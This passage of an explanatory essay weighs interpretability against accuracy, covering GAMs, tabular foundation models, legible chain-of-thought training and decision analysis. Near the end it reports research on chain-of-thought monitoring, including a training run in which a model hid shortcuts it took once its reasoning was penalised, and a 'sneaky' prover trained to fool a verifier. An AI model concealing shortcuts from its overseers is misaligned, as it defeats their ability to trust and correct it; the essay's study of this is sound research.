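Another example comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. When her team ran different algorithms on a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the team interpreted the results, found errors in the data and tried again, and the most accurate models were simple. Rudin concludes that readability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. The asthma case fits this conclusion, but people can also find faults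 in a black box, as they did when they used LIME on the classifier that relied on snow.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin wrote with colleagues, suggests that readers might find it "absolutely magical" that simple yet accurate models exist for so many real datasets. She also has a less magical explanation. Let $F$ be all the models the bank might use, $L(f)$ the error of a model $f$, and $f^*$ the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

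$$R_\varepsilon = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Models in the set can likewise use the same data in quite different ways and still be about equally accurate. Rudin argues that if the set is large, it probably includes at least one model that people can read.

The larger the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a short rule list. Suppose the bank can write 500 short rule lists, and each is as likely to be in the set as any other model. If 1 model in 100 is in the set, the chance that at least one of the lists qualifies is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%. If only 1 in 100,000 is, the chance is about 0.5%. This calculation is not a reliable estimate for a real dataset, because real rule lists resemble one another and may be less accurate than the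 average model because they are so simple.

Rashomon sets may be large in lending. People often default because they lose a job, fall ill or get divorced, and an application form can't show that any of these will happen. If no model can predict such events, many different models will come close to the same limit on accuracy. A bank therefore has a reason to search for a good readable model, but it can't easily tell how large the set is before it starts looking, so it may not find one.

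### What happens when researchers compare them

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five GAMs with six traditional models and reached the same conclusion.

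"No strict trade-off" means that black boxes aren't the only accurate models, but they could still be slightly more accurate on average. The evidence is also more limited than the number of runs suggests, because most runs were for tuning models or repeating tests on the same 20 datasets.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with 137 datasets for predicting a number and 79 for choosing between two classes. It covered 16 interpretable methods, counting a method twice if it was used for both tasks. It included no black boxes, so it can't show whether readable models are less accurate than black boxes, but it does show that readable models differ from one another. When predicting numbers, EBMs ranked first and linear models were near the bottom. When choosing between classes, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the others were hard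 to separate. A comparison that uses only a linear model to represent readable models may therefore exaggerate what the bank would lose.

Billa and colleagues also found what they call an "interpretability tax" in computing time. One method searches for the best possible small decision tree, whereas the ordinary method builds a tree one split at a time. The search produced much smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy, and took about 100 times as long to train. They limited each method's final training to 300 seconds, so a bank could probably spare the extra time.

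Other results do show a trade-off. Obster and co-authors compared algorithms on bicycle traffic in four cities and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less interpretable. They rated interpretability on a rank-based scale, and the finding depends partly on how they built that scale, since there is no agreed way to rank, say, a GAM against a decision tree.

Broader evidence comes from TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets. It rates models by Elo, the system used for chess players, treating each dataset as a match. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, it should win on a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of datasets, so a lead of 400 points means winning on about 91% of them. The figures below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). "Tuned" means someone searched for good settings and combined the predictions of several versions of the model. The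 last column gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset had a lower error than the model in that row, using the tuned version where there is one.

| Model | Can people read it? | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1957 | – | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | No | 1948 | – | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | 1859 | – | 7.6% |
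| LightGBM | No | 1184 | 1411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Yes | 1192 | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | No | 1000 | 1173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes | 861 | 988 | 33.8% |

LightGBM is a useful comparison because, like an EBM, it adds up many small decision trees. An EBM restricts each tree to one variable or a small group of them, while LightGBM's trees can combine variables freely. With default settings, the two perform almost equally well. After tuning, LightGBM is 157 points ahead and should win on about 71% of datasets. But the gaps in the last column, 17.1% and 20.6%, are fairly close, so LightGBM wins often but not by much. The EBM also beats the random forest, a black box that averages many large trees.

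If the benchmark had ended there, Rudin's claim would look roughly right. The bank might lose a little accuracy by choosing a well-made GAM, and it might accept that loss to be able to find an error like the asthma one in its own model.

### Tabular foundation models

The top three models in the table are tabular foundation models. Their developers train a large neural network on a huge variety of tables, many of them synthetic. The bank then gives the network its past loans and their outcomes, along with a new application, and the network predicts the new loan's outcome without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still understand very little about how these networks carry out their computations.

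Kumo-Tabular's rating implies that it should beat a tuned EBM on about 98% of datasets. It also leads EBMs by a wider margin than LightGBM does. Since *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best method's average advantage has grown from 14.4% to 20.6% over EBMs and from 8.3% to 17.1% over LightGBM. Some of the increase may come from having more competitors, since the best of 99 entries is more likely to have been lucky, but foundation models now hold all the top places. They are still improving. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a newer version of LimiX-2 leads a ranking of 109 entries with a rating of 1998.

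These are averages over many kinds of data. For lending, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin flip would score 0.5. The foundation model TabPFN-3 scored 0.764, CatBoost (another model made of many trees) scored 0.750, and logistic regression scored 0.715. Out of 100 such pairs of borrowers, the foundation model would rank about five more pairs correctly than logistic regression would.

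The gap was larger when Baesens and colleagues predicted how much of a loan the lender would lose after a default. TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%. However, they did not test a GAM on either task. Linear models were the best readable methods they tested, but in Billa and colleagues' study, linear models ranked near the bottom when the task was to predict a number.

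TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. AUC doesn't measure this kind of error. Baesens and colleagues say it matters less for deciding which applicants to approve than for estimating the bank's total risk, and that standard methods can correct it. But a bank that refuses every applicant with an estimated default risk above 20% would need to correct the model's estimates first.

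In medicine, foundation models don't always predict better than older black boxes. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that the foundation model TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost, a tree-based black box, on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease. On two large sets of intensive-care records, XGBoost scored higher, with 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other. A hospital would therefore have to compare the two on its own records.

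### Using a black box to build a readable model

Developers can also improve a GAM by using a foundation model to help choose which combinations of variables to add. Twenty variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and adding them all would make the GAM unreadable. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted TabPFN, a foundation model, to a dataset. For each case, they hid different combinations of variables from it to find out which ones it used together. They then added the combinations that came up most often to an EBM.

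They tried this on small datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 variables. For tasks that involved predicting a number, they ranked six models on each dataset, with 1 as the best. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM with four added combinations 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30, which puts the readable model between the two black boxes. The bank could use such an EBM without keeping TabPFN, just as the grandmasters could use AlphaZero's ideas without having AlphaZero at the board. Some of the added combinations may involve three variables, though, and a curve or a grid can't show those.

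*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) instead changes the foundation model itself. It replaces the model's final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. For the refused applicant, the bank could list the past borrowers who counted most towards her 40% and see whether they defaulted. Miftachov and colleagues report that the altered models performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. The earlier layers are still a black box, however, so the applicant could see which borrowers the model compared her with but not why it treated them as similar to her.

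### Readable to whom?

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that people can read a GAM, which is doubtful for some real datasets. One of the credit datasets that Baesens and colleagues used has 2,986 variables, and a GAM with a curve for each is more than any loan officer would study.

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability in two public policy settings. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important variables, and say how well they felt they understood it. Black boxes could be as understandable as models that researchers usually call interpretable, which had no general advantage. Giving people more information about a model sometimes made them do worse.

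*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by their Explainability* makes a related criticism of graphs like DARPA's. It found that algorithms fall into three groups by how well end users understand them, rather than along a smooth line, and that a model's mathematical form doesn't guarantee that users will understand it.

These findings weaken the case for giving every applicant a GAM and expecting her to understand it, but they matter less to the case for using one in a hospital. A person can guess a model's outputs correctly without being able to find a dangerous term in it, and the people who most need to find such terms are developers and doctors with time to look.

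### Images, sound and language

A GAM works on loan records because each column means something by itself. An income of $28,000, for example, is evidence about repayment. But the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence that a photograph shows a dog. If the dog moves slightly to the left, many of the pixels change even though the photograph still shows a dog. Sound recordings have the same problem, because a speaker who starts a moment later shifts all the numbers that follow. A model has to combine the raw numbers into features such as an ear or a syllable before a readable formula can use them, and deep neural networks are by far the best at that.

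The Rashomon argument may also be weaker here. A clear photograph usually contains everything needed to recognise the dog, so high accuracy is possible, which leaves room for complicated models to do much better than simple ones.

Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but says developers can build some kinds of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. For example, a network can classify a bird by matching parts of its picture, such as the head or a wing, with similar parts of training pictures. As with Miftachov and colleagues' foundation model, people can see which examples the network used, but how it calculates the similarity between two parts remains a black box.

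Developers can build a readable model for text that scores each word and adds up the scores. This can be good enough to filter spam, but it ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same total. It also can't write an answer to a question. Researchers have made small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, that people can partly read, but no known readable model performs nearly as well as the leading language models.

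## Does readable reasoning make language models less capable?

Nobody can read a leading language model's calculations the way a loan officer could read a GAM's curves, but the model can write out its reasoning in words. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many now write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because the network does only a limited amount of calculation for each token. Multiplying 37 by 24 in one step is hard, but a model that has already written "740" for 37 × 20 and "148" for 37 × 4 only has to add them.

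Because the model writes out its reasoning anyway, the text seems to provide an explanation with no extra work, but whether it stays readable depends on the training. Developers usually improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces any working that leads to right answers. The model starts out writing readably because it learned from human text, but the reward does nothing to preserve this habit. The model can use private abbreviations or switch languages without losing reward, as long as the answer is still right. A developer can add a reward for clarity, but the model may then get fewer answers right, a loss called the legibility tax.

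### DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek made an argument very similar to the 2020 one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It argued that making models copy human thought processes caps their performance and stops them from finding better, non-human ways to reason. It therefore trained a model called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

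DeepSeek began training its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so the human-style examples evidently didn't stop it from reaching R1-Zero's level. The score doesn't isolate the effect of readability, though, because R1 also went through other training that R1-Zero did not.

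DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same and accuracy in coding was slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable output. However, a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still skip steps or make no sense, so this test provides little evidence about whether requiring reasoning that people can check makes models less capable.

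### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that people could easily check. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right, were slower and less accurate with solutions the model wrote after this training than with those it wrote before.

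The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores them. Ideally, the verifier would accept all the prover's correct solutions, and no model of the prover's kind could get it to accept an incorrect one. The training went as follows:

1. Kirchner and colleagues split a set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for training each model.
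2. They trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. They trained the prover in two roles, assigned at random. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, trained both models again from their starting points, and repeated the process for several rounds.

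The reward shows where accuracy and legibility compete. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for any solution with a below-average score, whether or not the solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but under it the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

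With the reward above, it did. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that the verifier would accept, and it came to rely on subtler errors, such as a mistake in translating a word problem into an equation. The helpful prover got more problems right over successive rounds. Contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions, although nobody had trained it on human judgements. By the end, its solutions were as legible as before training and much more often correct.

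Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of a model trained to write readable solutions at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained for correctness alone. The difference of 20 percentage points is the legibility tax.

That is a large loss on easy mathematics, but some of it may come from the method. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning to write wrong solutions. The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. When it was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues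 suspect that their figure overstates the loss, because the model had to use the same text to work out the problem and to prove its answer.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right. They then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. In one role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and argue for it convincingly. In the other, it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one, which gave the verifier practice at spotting bad arguments. The reward also discouraged the translator from making the solver's wrong answers especially convincing.

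| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator changed the solver's answer in only about two of the 1,024 problems, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of that game didn't let the model reason before writing its proof, which may be a main reason for its low score. They also used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, although they observed that the translations became shorter and better organised.

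The translator is a kind of post hoc explainer, and like LIME or SHAP it doesn't change the original model's accuracy. In mathematics it doesn't matter much whether the translation describes how the solver really reached its answer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But it matters to the refused loan applicant, because nobody can prove that she would default, and a persuasive case for the refusal would not tell her whether the bank's model had relied on it.

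### Training with a weaker partner

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical test of legibility: whether a weaker model can take over partway through a solution without ruining it. During training, a stronger "senior" model and a frozen "junior" model write each solution together, and a coin toss decides which of them writes each word. Only solutions with the right final answer earn a reward. The senior therefore earns more reward if it writes in a way the junior can continue, and nobody has to define clear writing. After training, the senior works alone.

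In the main test, the senior was a small model trained on grade-school mathematics. It got 39% of the test problems right, while the junior got 24%. The senior had also learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, which the junior didn't do. It did this in 99% of its answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. By then its accuracy had fallen to 33%, and it later settled at around 30%.

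Most of this loss in accuracy seems to come from the simple learning method rather than from another legibility tax. The method discarded failed attempts, so the senior got more practice on easy problems than on hard ones. When West and colleagues trained the senior in the same way without the junior, it kept its brackets in 99% of answers, but its accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%. They then changed the method so that the senior also learned from failures and gave less weight to the junior's words. The brackets still disappeared, and accuracy stayed at around 40%.

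Tandem training can also change the language a model writes in. When the junior model worked in German, French or Serbian, the senior model switched from English to that language within 50 updates, and it switched to Bulgarian within 80.

So a model can drop a notation, or even a language, with little or no loss of capability. The senior lost nothing essential by giving up the brackets, because they only repeated sums it had already written in another form. It would be harder to show that a model can give up ideas as easily. If a stronger model's advantage came from steps that its junior could not continue, tandem training would discourage those steps, and readable reasoning could again make the model less capable.

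### How readable is the reasoning now?

Researchers disagree about how readable chains of thought already are, partly because they measure different things. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade the reasoning of five models on difficult problems that the models had answered correctly. It graded legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained all the steps needed to reach the answer). The models scored 97% to 99.9% for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, although it sometimes switched to Chinese.

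Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning, varying its length, and checked whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 larger models, the reasoning of the more accurate ones tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, but its reasoning ranked 11th for helpfulness. It had scored 99.7% for legibility in Emmons and colleagues' study, so its sentences are apparently easy to read but don't give a weaker reader enough information to finish the problem, much as an expert's proof can be clear line by line but skip a step that a student needs.

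The correlation doesn't show that helpful reasoning reduces accuracy. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models, and its reasoning was the most helpful. That reasoning was also long and quite repetitive, so the drawback in its case may be the extra time and computing power it takes.

Some chains of thought contain passages that people can't follow, and the evidence on whether these passages are useful is mixed. In one experiment, cutting off the illegible reasoning lowered accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the models needed it. But when models answered the same questions repeatedly, the illegibility of an attempt was not correlated with its correctness.

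Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps and writes the last four as gibberish. If researchers cut those four steps and make it answer, it has to guess. On another attempt, it may write the same four steps in plain English and be just as likely to get the answer right. Cutting the text tests whether the model needs the steps, and comparing attempts tests whether it matters how the model writes them. If this explanation is right, the model needs the steps but can write them legibly, so training it to write clearly might make it only slightly less capable.

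Less encouragingly, gibberish might help the model on some attempts and show that it has lost track of the problem on others, and the two effects could cancel out. The cutting test may also exaggerate how much the model needs the text, since answering from unfinished reasoning is an unfamiliar task. To settle the question, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a reward for clear writing, as DeepSeek did for language mixing.

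### Making the network itself readable

Chains of thought are only a model's output, and some researchers have tried to make the calculations that produce them readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of a network to another, are zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, which left each part with only a few connections to trace.

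The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance on that task. What remained was about one-sixteenth the size of the equivalent part of an ordinary network with the same overall performance. The quotation-mark task needed only 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another tells single marks from double ones, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text.

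Reading the network also exposed a fault on another task, in which the model had to track how deeply one list was nested inside another. Gao and colleagues found that the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and lead to mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

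These weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. This is the clearest support in language-model research for the claim that readability limits what AI can do. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

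Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has an approach that needs fewer resources. He keeps the usual number of parameters but changes what the network's units calculate. A typical unit takes two signals, $A$ and $B$, each between 0 (a feature is absent) and 1 (it is present). It computes either $A \times B$, which is high only if both features are present, or $A \times (1 - B)$, which is high if the first is present and the second is not. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The calculation behind that word includes a unit that combines a signal for superlatives with a signal for negation.

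A signal that hovers around 0.5 is hard to interpret, so Oskin adds a penalty, $v(1-v)$, that is lowest when a signal $v$ is at 0 or 1. A signal can also escape the penalty by getting stuck at 0 or 1 whatever the text says, and then it tells a reader nothing. The reason is that the average penalty depends on the signal's mean $\mu$ and its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{Var}(v)$$

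The penalty is zero both for a signal stuck at 1 and for one that is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it can't distinguish them. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) solves this by requiring every signal to vary by a minimum amount. In the resulting model, the signals that respond decisively to particular contexts make up 78% of those in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and 50% of those that the attention layers carry between tokens. The model performs about as well as a conventional one, but one of the earlier designs predicted words less well on one standard test.

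This result is much more encouraging for readable models than Gao and colleagues' result, but it comes from tiny models. The models in *Legible-by-Construction* have 125 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. Oskin trained each design only once, so small differences in performance could be due to chance. The network is also only partly readable. Most feed-forward signals respond to something definite, but only about half of them correspond to a category of words a person could name, and the model spreads abstract concepts across many units.

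### Readable reasoning can leave things out

A chain of thought can be easy to read without being faithful. DeepSeek's language reward, the prover-verifier game, Kim and Lee's translator and tandem training all reward text for its answer and for either its effect on a reader or the language it uses. None of them checks whether the text describes what the network computed. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret the network's internal calculations. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to be legible might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

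Pressure on a model's explanations can make them less open without changing its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

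## How would actionable and interpretable AI work?

A chain of thought helps its readers only if it accurately describes what the model did. Kott and colleagues avoid most of this problem with their proposal, actionable and interpretable AI (AI2), in which people judge a system from the outside. Users change the system's inputs, look at its outputs and decide whether to act on them.

They argue that trust builds over many interactions in which a system behaves predictably and well. They want users to gain this experience without seeing inside the model, and they borrow tools from decision analysis, the study of how to choose when goals conflict or facts are uncertain. The interpretable part of AI2 lets a user see what a recommendation depends on, and the actionable part helps her decide what to do about it.

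### Changing the inputs

Kott and colleagues use the example of someone buying a car with an AI system's help. To fill in the details, suppose she enters a budget of $30,000, a family of four and 8,000 miles of driving a year, and the system recommends a petrol hatchback. She raises the mileage to 25,000, expecting fuel costs to matter more, and the recommendation changes to a hybrid. That fits what she believes about cars, so she has a little more reason to trust the system. If it had changed to a pickup truck, she would have had reason to investigate before buying.

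This is a simple sensitivity analysis, which means varying inputs and observing how the output changes. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) trace the method to the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers first had the computing power for it, and list uses from hydrology to nuclear safety.

A test like this could have exposed the dangerous pattern in the pneumonia records. A doctor who changed a patient's file from "no asthma" to "asthma" would have seen the estimated risk of death fall, which contradicts what doctors know. She would have had to think of trying this, but then she would have known not to send asthma patients home on the model's advice.

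Comparing a model with one's own beliefs works less well when the model has learned things the user doesn't know. AlphaZero's detour with the bishop contradicted what a grandmaster believed about developing a piece, and the detour was right. When an output looked wrong, neither the doctor nor the grandmaster could tell from the output alone whether the model or their own belief was wrong. The doctor can settle it because she knows that asthma patients go straight to intensive care, but the grandmaster has to play out the moves.

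### Confidence, values and possible futures

An actionable AI would attach a level of confidence to each recommendation. Kott and colleagues call for "explicit quantifications and visualizations of user confidence in AI recommendations", which could mean the system's estimate of its chance of being right or the user's own degree of trust. The system's estimate is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Even an accurate estimate may not be enough to decide what to do. The system could estimate a 95% chance that an application contains malware, and the operator could still have a good reason to leave it running.

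Her reason may have to do with values, which Kott and colleagues would bring in through multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). The user lists the criteria she cares about, and each option gets a score on each criterion. She then gives every criterion a weight to express its importance to her, and a computer adds up the weighted scores:

$$V(a) = w_1 s_1(a) + w_2 s_2(a) + \dots + w_n s_n(a), \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

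Here $s_k(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A black box could supply some of the scores, since it may predict the effects of actions well. The user would still set the weights.

The scores may also depend on facts nobody knows yet. For such cases, Kott and colleagues add scenario analysis, in which the user describes several ways things could turn out and scores the options again in each, without having to say how likely each scenario is. If one option does well in all of them, she can choose it without knowing which scenario will happen.

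### The cyberattack in numbers

In Kott and colleagues' cyberattack case, the AI system recommends disabling an application that the operator's mission depends on. Suppose the alternative is to isolate the machine from the network while the application keeps running. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Option | Containing the threat | Keeping the mission running |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the application | 0.9 | 0.2 |
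| Isolate the machine | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Let $w$ be the weight on containment, so that the mission gets $1-w$. The totals are

$$V(\text{disable}) = 0.9w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.7w$$

$$V(\text{isolate}) = 0.7w + 0.6(1-w) = 0.6 + 0.1w$$

Disabling and isolating score equally when the weight on containment is $w = 2/3$. At a weight of 0.8, disabling scores 0.76 and isolating 0.68. With equal weights, isolating scores 0.65 and disabling 0.55. An operator who can't choose between weights of 0.45 and 0.55 for containment doesn't need to, because isolating scores higher at both.

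Now suppose the intruder may have a second way into the machine that doesn't use the application. Disabling the application is then much less effective, so its containment score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and its total becomes $0.2 + 0.3w$. Isolating now scores higher on both criteria, so its total is higher at every weight.

An operator who puts a weight of 0.8 on containment can also compare the cost of being wrong. If she isolates the machine and there is no second way in, she gives up 0.08 compared with the better choice. If she disables the application and there is one, she gives up 0.24. Someone who wants to limit the worst mistake would isolate the machine. If she is willing to guess the chance $p$ of a second way in, she can use the average scores, and the weight at which the recommendation flips becomes

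$$w = \frac{0.4}{0.6 - 0.4p}$$

A one-in-four chance raises the threshold from 2/3 to 0.8. If the chance is one in two, the threshold reaches 1, so disabling the application is never the better choice.

Without seeing inside the model, the operator has learned that the recommendation assumes she cares at least twice as much about containment as about the mission, and that it is worth spending the next few minutes checking for a second way in. She does not know whether disabling's containment score of 0.9 is right, but she can find out how much the recommendation depends on it. With a weight of 0.8 on containment, disabling stays ahead as long as that score is above 0.8, so the recommendation would change if the score were too high by slightly more than 0.1.

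The weights are harder to use than they look, because they depend on how each criterion is scaled. If the software rescales each criterion so that the worse option scores 0 and the better one scores 1, disabling the application gets 1 for containment and 0 for the mission, and isolating the machine gets the reverse. The recommendation then flips at a containment weight of 1/2. An operator who puts 60% on containment would therefore isolate the machine under the original scales and disable the application under the new ones, though neither the facts nor her priorities have changed. So the software has to prompt her to state how much containment she would give up for a given improvement in the mission's chances, not just how important containment is.

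A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. Shutting down the whole network might score 1 for containment and 0 for the mission. If containment has a weight of 0.8, the total would be 0.8, which beats both other options. A commander who cannot accept losing the mission needs a minimum mission score as well as weights.

### Inputs that matter only together

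Changing inputs one at a time can mislead a careful user. Suppose an intruder can break in only with both a stolen password and an open remote connection. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the password is stolen and 0 if it isn't, let $x_2$ be 1 if the connection is open and 0 if it isn't, and let the model's risk estimate be $y = x_1 x_2$. The user starts with both inputs at 0. She changes $x_1$ to 1, and the estimate stays at 0. She changes it back and sets $x_2$ to 1, and the estimate is still 0. She may conclude that neither input matters, even though changing both raises the estimate from 0 to 1.

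*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how little of a model this method covers. With ten inputs, the possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube with the starting case at its centre. Moving each input alone to its lowest and highest value gives 20 new points, all on the ball that just fits inside the cube. In three dimensions such a ball fills about half the cube, but in ten it fills only a quarter of 1%, so more than 99.75% of the space goes unexplored. The method also misses all 1,024 corners of the cube, where every input is at an extreme.

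The empty space matters only if the model behaves differently there. In a linear model, an input has the same effect everywhere, so testing it at one point is enough. A GAM without two-variable terms is nearly as easy to test, because moving one input through its range traces its whole curve. Testing one input at a time is therefore more reliable on models that people can already read than on black boxes, which are often attractive because they combine variables freely.

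Specialists make this mistake too. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity or uncertainty analysis from 19 fields. About a third of the papers changed inputs one at a time, although fewer than one in ten of the models were clearly linear. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), changing one input at a time is still the most common method, and most people outside the field think "sensitivity analysis" means only that.

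It is popular for good reasons. When a user changes a single input and the output changes, she knows that this input caused the change, "at least at that location in input space", as *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) puts it. That location may be the only one she cares about. The refused loan applicant in the earlier example, whose estimated risk is 40%, doesn't need to know how the bank's model treats every possible borrower. A clean payment record alone would lower her estimated risk to 20%, low enough for a loan, while an average income alone would lower it only to 25%.

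A user can of course change two inputs together, but ten inputs form 45 pairs and 120 triples. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) shows that changing one input at a time gives an incomplete picture even in a small model of one disease and two medical tests. It adds that the number of groups to try grows exponentially and that the results become hard to interpret. It recommends a global analysis instead, in which a computer varies all the inputs at once, usually at random, and works out how much each contributes to the variation in the output. A common measure is

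$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

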